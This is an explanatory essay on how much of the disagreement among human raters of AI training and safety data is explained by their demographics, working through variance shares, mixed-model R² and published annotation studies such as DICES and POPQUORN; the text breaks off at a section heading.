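# How Much of the Disagreement Between Raters Their Demographics Explain

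## What it means for demographics to explain disagreement

Developers of AI systems pay people to mark social media posts as toxic or harmless, score a chatbot's answers or pick the better of two responses, and they train and test their systems on the results. These people, called raters, often disagree about the same item. Dataset builders long treated such disagreement as a fault in the data, but some now keep every individual rating and record the raters' demographics, such as age, gender, ethnicity, education and country. Researchers can then ask how much of the disagreement is associated with those characteristics and how much comes from unrecorded differences between raters or from raters being inconsistent with themselves.

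In the statistical sense used here, demographics explain the part of the variance in ratings that would go away if one knew each rater's demographics. A characteristic can explain variance without causing it. If demographics explained most of the disagreement, a developer could capture the range of opinion by recruiting a balanced panel, and could guess a person's judgement from a short questionnaire. If they explain little, people who give identical answers to the questionnaire will still often disagree in their ratings.

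### A large gap and a small share

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes DICES, a collection of safety ratings of conversations between people and a chatbot. In its more balanced half, 104 US raters each judged all 350 conversations. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) discusses one in which a person proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the person returns. Sixty-one raters called this conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the difference.

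The gap of 34 percentage points between White and Black raters is large, but it explains only 11 to 12% of the variance in their answers, depending on rounding. Nine of the 25 White raters (0.36) and 16 of the 23 Black raters (0.70) said unsafe, which makes 25 of 48 overall, or 52%. If each answer is coded as 1 for unsafe and 0 for anything else, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.52 × 0.48, or about 0.25. If each person's answer is then replaced with their group's average, the variance is (25/48) × (23/48) × 0.34², or about 0.029. The share explained is the second variance divided by the first.

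The other 88% or so is within the groups, since nine White raters called the conversation unsafe and seven Black raters did not. Someone guessing all 48 answers without knowing anybody's race would do best by always guessing "unsafe", and would be right 25 times. Knowing race would raise that to 32, which still leaves one guess in three wrong. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, warns against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from the group's average.

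The same arithmetic has puzzled statisticians in other fields. Gelman (2024), in *This well-known paradox of R-squared is still buggin me*, takes two states of equal size, one voting 55–45 for the Democrats and the other 55–45 for the Republicans. Knowing a voter's state explains 1% of the variance in individual votes. If the states split 70–30 in opposite directions, it explains 16%. When two groups are the same size and their vote shares are equally far above and below one half, the share of variance explained is the square of the gap between them, which makes moderate gaps look tiny. Gelman tentatively suggests that the variance between individual voters is an odd denominator, because people usually care about aggregates.

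Abelson (1985) calculated in *A Variance Explanation Paradox* that differences in skill between major-league batters explain about a third of 1% of the variance in whether a single time at bat produces a hit. The median guess among 61 psychologists at Yale was 25%. Skill still matters a great deal over a season, because its small effects accumulate while luck averages out. Group differences between raters can accumulate too. Suppose panels of 20 people decide whether the lynching-tree conversation is safe, with half of the panels all White, half all Black, and the rates of 36% and 70% unchanged. Race then explains about 72% of the variance in the panels' averages, even though it is a poor guide to one person's answer.

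The 11 to 12% comes from a conversation that Homan and colleagues chose as an illustration, so it may not be typical. The gap between the two groups is also uncertain because they had only 25 and 23 people. A standard 95% interval for the gap runs from about 7 to 60 points, which corresponds to explained shares from below 1% to about 36%. The share also depends on who is in the pool. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers in the main ethnic groups, and with equal numbers a gap explains close to the largest share it can. With one Black rater for every seven White raters, the same two rates would explain about 5%. *partR2*, a paper on dividing explained variance among predictors, states that an explained share describes a population only if the variation in the sample represents that population.

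### The parts of a rating

One conversation cannot show whether a rater is strict in general or objected to this exchange in particular. For that one needs many ratings from each person, and a way of writing each rating as a sum. For rater i and item j:

rating(i, j) = m + a(j) + b·x(i) + c(j)·x(i) + u(i) + e(i, j)

- m is the average over everything.
- a(j) is the item effect. Some conversations strike nearly everyone as worse than others.
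- b·x(i) is the demographic effect. x(i) holds the rater's recorded characteristics as numbers, for instance 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, and b is how far that group's ratings differ on average across all items.
- c(j)·x(i) is the attribute-by-item interaction, a group difference that appears on item j and not on others.
- u(i) is the stable rater effect that remains. Of two people with the same recorded characteristics, one may be stricter across the board.
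- e(i, j) is noise, meaning whatever is left.

The rater intercept is a rater's general tendency to score high or low, b·x(i) + u(i). In a model that already includes the demographic effect, b·x(i), the intercept the software estimates is only the remainder, u(i).

Homan and colleagues use a model of this kind, with an intercept for every rater and every conversation, and they point out that the coefficient for race can also vary by conversation, which is the c(j) term. Across the 1,340 conversations they analysed, they saw no clear difference by race or ethnicity taken alone. If b is close to zero, the 34-point gap in the lynching-tree example must come from the interaction or from chance. A regression that contains only b would average that gap with those in the other conversations, and race would appear to explain almost nothing.

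Observed heterogeneity, represented by the two terms containing x(i), is the part of the stable differences between raters that varies with their recorded characteristics. Unobserved heterogeneity is the stable part that no recorded characteristic captures. Economists who study consumer choice make the same distinction. In *Discrete Choice Modeling*, Greene writes that observable differences between choosers are usually demographics, and that unobservable ones usually enter the model as random effects, which the analyst treats as draws from a distribution. Unobserved differences may vary smoothly from lenient to strict, or raters may fall into latent types, which are groups with similar preferences that a researcher identifies from their choices rather than from a questionnaire. Types can overlap with demographics, so if one type consisted mostly of older people, age would explain part of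 it.

The noise term can include stable reactions. A person may have a settled reaction to one particular item, unrelated to that person's general strictness or demographics. When each rater judges each item only once, we can't distinguish such a reaction from a slip of attention. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated the emojis that several language models had produced for the same sentences, so each person judged each sentence more than once, though with different emojis. The rater accounted for 29.1% of the variance, the combination of rater and sentence for 22.9%, the difficulty of the sentence for 7.3% and residual noise for 32.6%. With a single judgement per sentence, the 22.9% would have been counted as noise. Three people are far too few to estimate how much raters in general differ, let alone to split the 29.1% by age or gender, but the figures show that noise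 in a simpler design may include a good deal of opinion. Asking people the same question twice is a more direct check.

### The choice of denominator

Most published figures for explained variance come from mixed models, which are regressions that combine ordinary coefficients (fixed effects) with random effects. Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth (2017) define two measures for these models in *The coefficient of determination R² and intra-class correlation coefficient from generalized linear mixed-effects models revisited and expanded*. Marginal R² is the variance explained by the fixed effects divided by the total variance. Conditional R² also counts the variance explained by the random effects. If demographics are the fixed effects and items and raters are the random effects, marginal R² is the share of variance explained by demographics, and conditional R² is the share explained by demographics,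 items and raters together.

An invented dataset makes the difference concrete.

| Source of variance | Share of all variance |
|---|---|
| Items | 45% |
| Demographics | 3% |
| Other stable differences between raters | 20% |
| Noise | 32% |

Marginal R² is 3% and conditional R² is 68%. But stable differences between raters make up only 23 percentage points of the total variance, and demographics explain 3 of those 23 points, or 13%.

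Both figures are correct. The 3% measures how much a demographic questionnaire would help a developer predict a single rating of a randomly chosen item. The 13% measures how well demographics can stand in for the lasting differences between people. A third figure applies to disagreement in the everyday sense, where two people rate the same item differently. Differences between items then drop out of the total, and demographics explain 3 of the remaining 55 points, a little over 5%.

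Marginal R² alone cannot answer the second of these questions. Suppose the other stable differences accounted for 2% of the variance instead of 20%, and noise for 50%. Marginal R² would still be 3%, but demographics would explain 60% of the stable differences between raters. A low marginal R² can therefore occur either because people differ deeply for unrecorded reasons or because they hardly differ and answer carelessly.

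Conditional R² depends on which random effects the analyst includes. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) fit an intercept for each text but none for each rater. Applied to the invented dataset, their model would give a conditional R² of 48%. The unexplained 52% would combine the 20 points of stable difference with the 32 points of noise. In the real datasets they studied, neither the text nor the raters' attributes explained 25 to 70% of the variance. Hu and Collier suggest that unmeasured personality, moral beliefs and lived experience could account for it. These probably account for some of it, but the model cannot show how much because the unexplained variance also includes inconsistent answering. They tried a rater effect and left it out because the coefficients barely changed, which is a fair reason if one wants only the coefficients.

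Conditional R² also doesn't show what demographics add. When Homan and colleagues added demographics and the phase of data collection to a model that already had rater and conversation intercepts, conditional R² rose from 0.588 to 0.604. The intercepts already accounted for most of the variance that the new predictors could explain, so adding the predictors mainly reattributed that variance to them.

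Marginal R² can also miss part of what demographics explain. If an analyst lets the effect of race vary at random from item to item, that variation counts as a random effect and enters only conditional R². R² also depends on the scale used. For yes-or-no answers, analysts often compute it on an assumed continuous scale underlying the answers. One common choice is the probit scale, which sets the variance of the noise to 1. On that scale, the lynching-tree gap explains about 16% of the variance instead of 11 to 12%, for the same people and answers. Shares from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

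### What cancels in a comparison

Much of the data used to train chatbots consists of choices between two responses, with no scores. This changes what demographics can explain, because raters can score responses differently and still make the same choice. If one rater gives two responses 2 and 3 out of 5, and another gives them 4 and 5, their scores differ by two points on each response, but both prefer the second.

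A rater's choice between responses A and B depends on their score for A minus their score for B. In the sum above, the overall average m, the demographic effect b·x(i) and the stable rater effect u(i) are the same for both responses, so they cancel. This leaves the difference in general quality a(A) − a(B), the difference between the two interactions [c(A) − c(B)]·x(i), and noise. For example, if older people score every response half a point lower, that doesn't affect which response they choose. Age can affect the choice only if older people react differently to something that one response has and the other lacks, such as slang, a refusal or a political claim.

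*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) reviews the standard models, in which the chance that a person prefers one object to another depends only on the difference between the objects' worths. So two people can give identical answers even if one likes all the objects and the other dislikes them all. A characteristic of the person, such as age, "cannot be included" in the usual linear form of the model unless it interacts with the objects.

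In Cattelan's worked example, 303 students in Vienna choose between six universities for a semester abroad, two at a time. The model includes an interaction between knowing a language and the university where it is spoken, so knowing French affects choices that involve Paris but not a choice between Milan and Stockholm. By the model's estimates, a student who knows English and whose main subject is not management prefers London to Paris with a probability of about 78%, which falls to 55% if the student also knows French.

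A share measured on scores therefore does not apply directly to choices. If the 3% for demographics in the invented dataset were all general strictness or leniency, demographics would explain none of the choices between responses, whereas if it were all interaction, they would still help to explain them. Where people may answer "no preference", though, the threshold for doing so can differ from person to person, and Cattelan describes models that relate it to personal characteristics. Demographics could then help to explain who declares a tie, without explaining which response the others favour.

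### Why significance is not a share

Many studies report statistically significant demographic coefficients. A coefficient is significant when a difference as large as the observed one would be surprising if there were no real difference. With enough ratings, even very small differences are significant, so significance doesn't mean that the characteristic explains a good part of the ratings, though readers easily take it that way.

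*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of labels for social media posts about US elections, found that raters' political affiliation was associated with labelling a post as conspiracy content (p < 0.001, over about 3,000 label assignments). The association was weak, with a Cramér's V of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a label that is either present or absent, the square of V is the share of variation explained, which here is about half of 1%. Even the strongest associations in the study, with area of residence, had a V of only about 0.15, which explains roughly 2%. For a given V, the test statistic grows in proportion to the number of assignments, so the same association in 300 assignments would have been far from significant.

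The test can also give the wrong answer when it treats one person's ratings as if they came from many people. *Who and What?* (2026) reruns an analysis of POPQUORN, a dataset in which US crowdworkers rated material such as Reddit comments and emails. With intercepts for items only, Black raters scored 0.18 points higher than the reference group, with a standard error of 0.045 and a p-value of 0.00004. When the model also had rater intercepts, the estimate barely changed, at 0.19, but the standard error rose to 0.16 and the p-value to 0.24. The first model had treated every rating as independent evidence about the group, although a limited number of people had each rated many items. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports a similar change in labels of tweets, where the effect of gender was no longer significant in a model that allowed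 for differences between tweets and between raters.

Such reversals do not show that the group differences are zero. In the POPQUORN analysis, the coefficient for Hispanic or Latino raters was about −0.40 in both models, which is not small, yet it also lost its significance. There were too few raters to tell whether the difference was real. Even a large difference that is certainly real may explain little, because the share of variance explained depends on the size of the group as well as the gap. If 2% of raters belong to a group whose average is one standard deviation from everyone else's, membership explains only about 2% of the variance in ratings.

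## Regressions of ratings on rater attributes

Hu and Collier fitted the same regression, with an intercept for each text, to ten sets of ratings, so their results show how the explained share varies between tasks. Four sets come from studies that reported significant group differences. Two of these are the POPQUORN ratings of the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of emails, which Pei and Jurgens produced for *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023). The other two are toxicity ratings from US crowdworkers, which Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues collected for *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) and Kumar, Kelley and colleagues for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021). The remaining six sets cover the sentiment of tweets that mention youth or age, the acceptability of everyday conduct (Social-Chem-101 and NLPositionality), toxicity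 (also NLPositionality), social bias in posts (SBIC) and irony (EPIC).

| Ratings | Recorded attributes | Marginal R² | Conditional R² | Share of disagreement about the same text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Kumar and colleagues | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 10.6% | 34.9% | 14.0% |
| Conduct, Social-Chem-101 | Demographics | 9.7% | 43.2% | 14.6% |
| Irony, EPIC | Demographics | 9.1% | 28.9% | 11.3% |
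| Toxicity, Sap and colleagues | Demographics, attitudes | 4.5% | 61.1% | 10.4% |
| Sentiment of tweets | Demographics, attitudes | 3.6% | 32.9% | 5.1% |
| Social bias, SBIC | Demographics | 3.1% | 75.8% | 11.4% |
| Offensiveness, POPQUORN | Demographics | 2.9% | 31.9% | 4.1% |
| Toxicity, NLPositionality | Demographics | 1.7% | 43.2% | 2.9% |
| Politeness, POPQUORN | Demographics | 1.4% | 45.4% | 2.5% |
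| Conduct, NLPositionality | Demographics | 0.5% | 51.3% | 1.0% |

The last column leaves out the differences between texts (conditional minus marginal R²) and divides marginal R² by the variance that remains.

Hu and Collier's text gives the range of marginal R² as 1.4% to 10.6%, but their table includes a lower value, 0.5% for conduct in NLPositionality. The median of the ten values is about 3%. In the last column, which shows the share of disagreement explained, the median is about 8% and the datasets rank differently. In SBIC, for example, differences between posts make up 73% of the variance, so a marginal R² of 3.1% amounts to 11.4% of the disagreement. These shares are still small, but the method can find large ones, since attributes of the same kinds explained 72% of the variance in Americans' presidential votes in 2012.

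The highest figure, 10.6%, covers more than demographics, because Kumar and colleagues also asked raters whether toxic content was a problem, how technology affects people's lives and which kinds of websites they used. On a sample of 600 of these ratings, Hu and Collier removed one attribute at a time and recorded how far R² fell. The falls for all fifteen attributes add up to 15.5 percentage points. Demographics in the narrow sense, led by race and LGBTQ status, account for 8.2 points, the questions about technology, toxic content and websites for 4.2, and politics and the importance of religion for 3.1. This division is rough because the attributes overlap, but it suggests that demographics alone would explain about half of the 10.6%.

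Demographics alone explain 9 to 10% of the disagreement in Social-Chem-101 and EPIC. EPIC's raters came from five countries, and removing country of residence lowered the share explained more than removing any other attribute. An international pool doesn't guarantee a high share, though. NLPositionality's volunteers lived in 87 countries, and its data gave two of the three lowest shares, although much of the volunteers' background information is missing.

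### Why these figures are not a ceiling

Hu and Collier's model adds a fixed amount to the predicted rating for each attribute. It has no term for combinations of attributes, so it can't capture a difference between how Black women rate and what their race and gender separately predict. It also has no attribute-by-item interactions, so if a group rates some texts higher than other raters do and other texts lower, the differences cancel out. An attribute with a nonlinear effect, such as a numerical score where raters at both ends react most strongly, would lose part of its explanatory power. The model also omits traits that nobody recorded. Hu and Collier call the regression a weak baseline for these reasons.

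The method also pushes the figures up because Hu and Collier measured the fit on the same ratings that they used to estimate the coefficients, and even meaningless attributes fit such data a little by chance. For example, marginal R² for the toxicity ratings of Kumar and colleagues was 10.6% on the full data but 20% on the sample of 600 ratings. Fifteen attributes with several answers each can easily require 40 coefficients, and 40 meaningless coefficients would on average explain about 7% of the variance in 600 ratings. The full dataset is far too large for chance to matter that much, but a dataset with few raters can have the same problem even if it contains thousands of ratings, because the attributes vary only between people.

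The model has no rater effect, so its figures also don't measure the share of stable differences between raters that demographics explain. We can estimate that share roughly for POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings. When *Who and What?* re-analyzed them, adding rater intercepts raised the standard error of the coefficient for Black raters from 0.045 to 0.16, which multiplies its square by about 12.6. Each person rated 50 comments, so the expected multiplier is 1 + 49ρ, where ρ is the share of the leftover variance that comes from stable differences between raters. That makes ρ about 0.24, so these differences are about 16% of all variance. Demographics explained another 2.9%, so they account for roughly 15% of the stable differences (2.9 out of about 19).

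Some of that 15% is also due to chance. Pei and Jurgens's model has 16 demographic coefficients for about 250 raters, and 16 meaningless ones would explain 6 to 7% of the differences between that many raters. The usual correction for this lowers the 15% to about 9%. The calculation uses two rounded standard errors, so it gives only an order of magnitude, but it suggests that about nine-tenths of the lasting differences between POPQUORN's raters were unrelated to the average effects of their recorded demographics.

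### The size of the significant effects

In POPQUORN's politeness ratings, 14 of the 16 demographic coefficients were significant at the 5% level, yet demographics explained only 1.4% of the variance. Pei and Jurgens found that, on a scale from 1 to 5, Black raters scored the emails 0.19 points higher than Asian raters, people aged 50 to 54 scored them 0.31 higher than people under 25, and college graduates scored them about 0.15 lower than people with a high school education. Women scored them 0.04 lower than men, which was also significant. The ratings came from only 506 people, so some of these coefficients would probably not remain significant if the regression included rater intercepts.

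Kumar and colleagues had a much larger pool. Each of 17,280 people rated 20 comments drawn from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and Kumar and colleagues modelled how often each person called a comment at least moderately toxic. Holding the other attributes constant, they report these odds ratios:

| Comparison | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Religion very important, compared with not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+, compared with not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 |
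| Has been a target of toxic content | 1.48 |
| Advanced degree, compared with high school | 1.37 |
| Parent, compared with non-parent | 1.33 |
| Aged 18–24, compared with 35–44 | 1.24 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | 1.13 |
| Female, compared with male | 0.95 (not significant) |
| Has witnessed toxic content | 0.78 |

If 30% of other raters would flag a comment, an odds ratio of 1.64 means that 41% of LGBTQ+ raters would. With 16% of the pool identifying as LGBTQ+, this considerable gap explains less than 1% of the variance in whether people flag the comment. The gap for minorities, with an odds ratio of 1.13, explains less than 0.1%. The two results about experience need some caution because raters reported their experience after rating the comments, and having just called several comments toxic may make someone more likely to remember having been a target.

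In the first of two studies by Sap and colleagues, 641 people rated the same 15 posts, of which five were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five were vulgar. Black raters gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5 and White raters 3.59, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations. The gap between women and men was 0.32 standard deviations. Since only 13% of the raters were Black, race explains about 1% of the variance in people's average scores. Gender explains about 2.5%, political orientation 14%, and scores on a questionnaire about racist beliefs even more.

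These shares are for averages over five posts, so the shares for single ratings would be smaller. In the second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with about six raters per post, and Sap and colleagues included a random effect for each rater. Neither race, gender nor politics was significantly associated with ratings of the anti-Black posts. The 4.5% in Hu and Collier's table comes from this study. With 173 raters, 20% of them Black, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations could easily go undetected, so the second study doesn't contradict the first.

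### Content about the rater's own group

One would expect group differences to be largest when the content concerns the rater's own group, as in the lynching-tree conversation. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) designed the study in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* around this idea. They recruited three pools of raters (African American, LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who were neither) and collected five ratings from each pool for each of 25,500 news comments. They had selected a third of the comments for mentioning African Americans and another third for mentioning LGBTQ people.

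On average, the pools differed very little in how they rated toxicity. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ pool and 0.99 times those of the African American pool, and the second difference was not significant. For identity attacks, the ratios were 0.91 against the LGBTQ pool and 0.94 against the African American pool. Threats showed the largest gaps, at 0.82 and 0.71 respectively, while for insults the control pool's odds were slightly higher than the African American pool's. The screening of raters may have narrowed the gaps, because candidates had to answer at least 75% of the test questions correctly and saw explanations for those they got wrong. However, the test contained no ambiguous questions about the two groups.

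Goyal and colleagues point out that the pools disagreed in both directions, which an average across comments hides. On about 12% of comments, the average toxicity scores of a specialised pool and the control pool differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of these comments, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with 49% of the comments on which the pools' averages were identical. Goyal and colleagues take this as support for using specialised pools.

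That support is weaker than it looks, because each pool had only five people, and two random groups of five from the same population will often differ too. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, the averages of two such groups will differ by a point or more in over 10% of cases. Many comments are less divisive than that, but chance could still account for much of the 12%. Comments on which the averages match exactly are probably often ones that nobody found toxic, and such comments may seldom mention identities. So the contrast between 71% and 49% may show that people of all backgrounds disagree more about comments that mention identities. Testing this would require splitting the control pool at random and checking how often its halves disagree about the same comments. Where the pools did disagree strongly, the control pool judged more of the comments toxic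 than the African American pool did, 7.2% against 4.5%.

The other studies give the expectation mixed support. Sap and colleagues found the racial gap of 0.30 on anti-Black posts. They had also expected White raters to find harmless posts in African American English more offensive than Black raters did, but the gap on those posts was smaller (0.14) and not significant. On the anti-Black posts, gender mattered as much as race, although the posts were not about gender, and Black and White raters did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts. In POPQUORN, the coefficient for Black raters is nearly the same for office emails (0.19) as for Reddit comments (0.18), though both estimates are fairly uncertain. In Kumar and colleagues' study, LGBTQ+ raters were more likely to call a random comment toxic, whatever it was about. Among the kinds of toxicity they labelled, the increase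 was largest for threats.

Group differences may still be largest on content about the group. Single examples suggest this, but a proper test needs an interaction term between the rater's group and the group the text is about, and Goyal and colleagues' regression doesn't have one. These studies do show that selecting content about a group does not by itself produce large average differences between its members and everyone else.

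### The null results on gender

Datasets record gender more consistently than any other rater attribute, and it seldom explains much of the disagreement. Biester, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender across NLP Tasks*, tested its effect on four kinds of rating: the emotions in news headlines, the similarity and relatedness of words, the sentiment of texts, and how certain a writer is that a statement is true. They compared the distributions of men's and women's ratings, then shuffled the gender labels among the raters up to 10,000 times to see how often a gap as large arose by chance. Because they shuffled the labels by rater rather than by rating, the test does not count one person's many ratings as independent evidence.

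Only one difference between men and women was significant, although they seemed at first to differ on every task. In the sentiment ratings, men chose intermediate labels such as "somewhat positive" more often than women did. This result is a little doubtful because Biester and colleagues looked at the charts before deciding which difference to test. They found no significant evidence on any task that women or men agreed more with their own gender than with the other, or that the combined label was closer to one gender's views.

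How much these null results rule out depends on the number of raters. Only three men and three women rated the headlines. Six people can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the most extreme split would arise by chance one time in ten, and this dataset could hardly have revealed a gender difference. The word ratings came from 353 people, and comparing averages across that many people would detect a gap of 0.3 standard deviations about four times in five. A gap that large explains about 2% of the variance in people's averages. The sentiment ratings came from almost 1,500 people, enough to detect a gap half as large just as often. The word and sentiment results therefore make a large overall gender effect unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

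The word pairs were especially likely to show a difference, since some of them reflected associations common among men or among women. But none of the four tasks concerns abuse or discrimination, and Biester and colleagues warn against extending their results to other tasks or demographic groups. The small coefficients for gender in POPQUORN and the non-significant one in Kumar and colleagues' data are consistent with Biester and colleagues' results. Sap and colleagues' gap of 0.32 on anti-Black posts is not, and gender may matter for judgements of prejudice in a way that it doesn't for words or sentiment.

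### Effects that change direction

If a group's average effect were a fixed property of the group, it would at least have the same sign in different datasets. Two studies from 2025 give indirect evidence on this by measuring how often language models give the same label as individual raters. If a model agrees more with one group than another, the groups must differ in their ratings or in the texts they rated.

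Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, compared three language models' labels with about 220,000 human ratings from five datasets of offensive or hateful language. The models' labels correlated more closely with women's ratings in four datasets and with men's in the fifth, SBIC, though not every gap was statistically reliable. Two of the three models matched Hispanic raters slightly better than White raters in SBIC, but all three did the opposite in two other datasets. Only the gap between Black and White raters was consistent, with the models closer to White raters in all five datasets. Part of that gap could be an artefact, because averages over a small group are noisier, which lowers their correlation with the models' labels. But Black raters also matched the models less often in a regression on individual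 ratings, which avoids this problem.

That regression, which predicts whether a model and a rater chose the same label, had a pseudo-R² of 0.015 when it contained only the dataset, gender and ethnicity. Pseudo-R² measures fit for yes-or-no outcomes, so it isn't comparable with the shares above. It rose to 0.213 when Alipour and colleagues added the difficulty of the text, the rater's sensitivity compared with others who rated the same text, the rater's agreement with their own demographic group, and the label the rater chose. Difficulty can confound a group comparison because if one group happens to receive more of the hard texts, models' labels will match its labels less often, even if its members judge as everyone else does.

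The rise to 0.213 exaggerates how much better these factors predict a rating's match with the model than demographics do, because Alipour and colleagues calculated every factor from the ratings, including the rating whose match they were trying to predict. A label far from everyone else's will usually also be far from the model's.

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) found similar reversals in four sets of ratings. The three models it tested agreed more with White raters on POPQUORN's two tasks and less on toxicity in NLPositionality. Disagreement among a text's raters was by far the strongest predictor of whether a model matched a given rater, partly because one label cannot match all the raters when they chose different ones. The group differences were small, with predicted probabilities of agreement between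 0.46 and 0.55. Within a dataset, the models generally agreed more with the same groups, which suggests that the reversals come from the texts and the raters more than from the models.

The reversals could reflect real attribute-by-item interactions, since emails, Reddit comments and hate speech may divide people along different lines. They could also come from the small number of raters. Only 65 of the people who rated offensiveness in POPQUORN were not White, and a few unusually strict or lenient individuals among them could change the sign of a small effect. Each comment received about nine ratings, of which about two came from raters who were not White, too few to show whether they judged that comment differently as a group.

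## Safety ratings with many raters for each conversation

Aroyo and colleagues designed DICES to have enough ratings of each conversation to compare groups of raters. Most labelling projects collect three to five ratings per conversation, but each of the 1,340 conversations in DICES has between 60 and 104. The conversations come from a larger set in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each has at most five turns, and the raters judge the chatbot's last reply.

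Homan and colleagues describe three phases of data collection:

| Phase | Conversations | Raters | Raters' location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 96 | US and India |
| 2 | The same 990 | 96, including 13 from phase 1 | US and India, in equal numbers for each conversation |
| 3 | 350 new ones | 104 | US |

Thirty-one raters were removed as unreliable, partly because they disagreed with others unusually often. Suspicious cases were checked by hand, but removing raters for frequent disagreement can also exclude people with sincere but unusual views, which makes the remaining raters look more alike.

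Each rater's overall verdict on a conversation is derived from their answers to 16 questions in phase 3, or 24 in the earlier phases, about harm, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy such as promoting a brand. A single "unsafe" answer makes the verdict unsafe. If there is none, a single "unsure" makes it unsure, and otherwise it is safe. Two raters can therefore reach the same verdict for unrelated reasons. The rule also magnifies small differences in strictness. A rater with a 1% chance of answering "unsafe" to each of 16 questions, independently, would call 15% of conversations unsafe. With a 2% chance, the figure is 28% for 16 questions and 38% for 24.

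### What the extra ratings add

In phase 3, which Aroyo and colleagues released as DICES-350, 25 White and 23 Black raters judged every conversation. As in the lynching-tree example, the estimate of the gap between the two groups on a single conversation is still imprecise, but with only five ratings per conversation, one of the groups would often have no raters at all. With 350 such gaps, researchers can also test whether the gaps are larger overall than chance would produce. Even if race made no difference to anyone's answers, about 17 of the 350 conversations would show a gap significant at the 5% level.

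Extra ratings from the same people help less in estimating a group's general strictness. A rater's lapses in attention average out over 350 conversations, but their strictness does not. If strictness varies between individuals with a standard deviation of s, chance alone gives the difference between the averages of 25 White and 23 Black raters a standard error of 0.29s. Reducing this error requires more raters, however many conversations each one judges.

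### Explained variance in the regression models

Homan and colleagues code each verdict as 0 for safe, 1 for unsure and 2 for unsafe. They fit ordered probit models, which treat the three verdicts as ranges on a continuous scale where the noise has a variance of 1. Adding demographics barely raises conditional R², to 0.604. Marginal R² is 0.281 with demographics, and 0.297 when the model also includes interactions between ethnicity and the other characteristics.

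The predictors behind the 0.281 include the phase of data collection, which Homan and colleagues associate with the largest differences in ratings. Phase 3 had harsher conversations, fewer questions and no raters in India, so its effect isn't demographic, and the 0.281 shouldn't be read as the share that demographics explain.

The marginal R² of 0.281 also seems to have a smaller denominator than the conditional R². If the two shared a denominator, noise would make up 39.6% of the variance, the predictors 28.1%, and the rater and conversation intercepts the remaining 32.3%, which is a combined variance of about 0.8. But the appendix's estimates of the intercept variances add up to 1.56. The figures fit much better if the marginal R² leaves both intercepts out of its denominator. The predictors would then have a variance of 0.39, or about 13% of the total with the intercepts included.

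A more direct test is how far the variance of the rater intercepts falls when demographics enter the model, since the intercepts then contain only what demographics leave unexplained. The appendix lists the standard deviations of the intercepts in exponentiated form, and converting them gives:

| Model | Variance of rater intercepts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No demographics | 0.71 | 0.60–0.87 |
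| Demographics and phase | 0.81 | 0.66–1.02 |
| The same, plus combinations with ethnicity | 0.65 | 0.53–0.83 |

The variance rises when demographics are added, which would be strange if both models were fitted to the same raters, but they probably were not. Forty-four of the 252 raters gave no ethnicity, and regression software normally drops anyone with a missing predictor. The second model's measure of prediction error, which is a sum over ratings, is 16% lower than the first model's. Dropping 44 raters would lower it by about that much, whereas adding demographics could hardly improve the predictions, because the model already estimates how strict each rater is.

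Many of the missing raters may have lived in India. The estimated effect for South Asian raters in phase 2 has an interval from 0.04 to 25, which is so wide that the model seems to have included no such raters, even though half the ratings in that phase came from India. The second and third models do appear to use the same raters. The variance is 19% lower in the third model than in the second, but the intervals around the two variance estimates overlap widely, and the third model has 49 more coefficients for only about 208 people.

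In the second model, the predictors have a variance of 0.39 and the rater intercepts 0.81, so demographics would account for about a third of the stable differences between raters even if we credited them with the whole effect of phase. Roughly half of the 0.39 comes from the contrast between South Asian raters and everyone else. At least 25 of the 46 South Asian raters took part in the phases that recruited in India, and the models have no term for country, so this contrast could largely be a difference between Indian and American raters. Based on these data, the share that demographics explain could be anywhere from almost nothing to about a third.

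The same contrast qualifies Homan and colleagues' conclusion that ratings do not clearly vary by ethnicity alone. They base it on the third model, where the coefficients for ethnicity apply only to the reference group, men with degrees in phase 1. In the second model, South Asian and Indigenous raters were clearly stricter than White raters, and East Asian raters were more lenient. Black and White raters didn't clearly differ in either model.

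Homan and colleagues also report that South Asian raters reacted especially strongly to the harsher conversations of phase 3. The estimated chance that they would call a conversation unsafe rose from 11% in phase 1 to 63% in phase 3, compared with a rise from 7% to 13% for White raters. But phase 3 had a new pool of raters, with at most 21 South Asians, all in the US. The South Asian raters in the two phases were different people in different countries, so the rise may have little to do with how raters react to harsher content.

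### Age and combined characteristics

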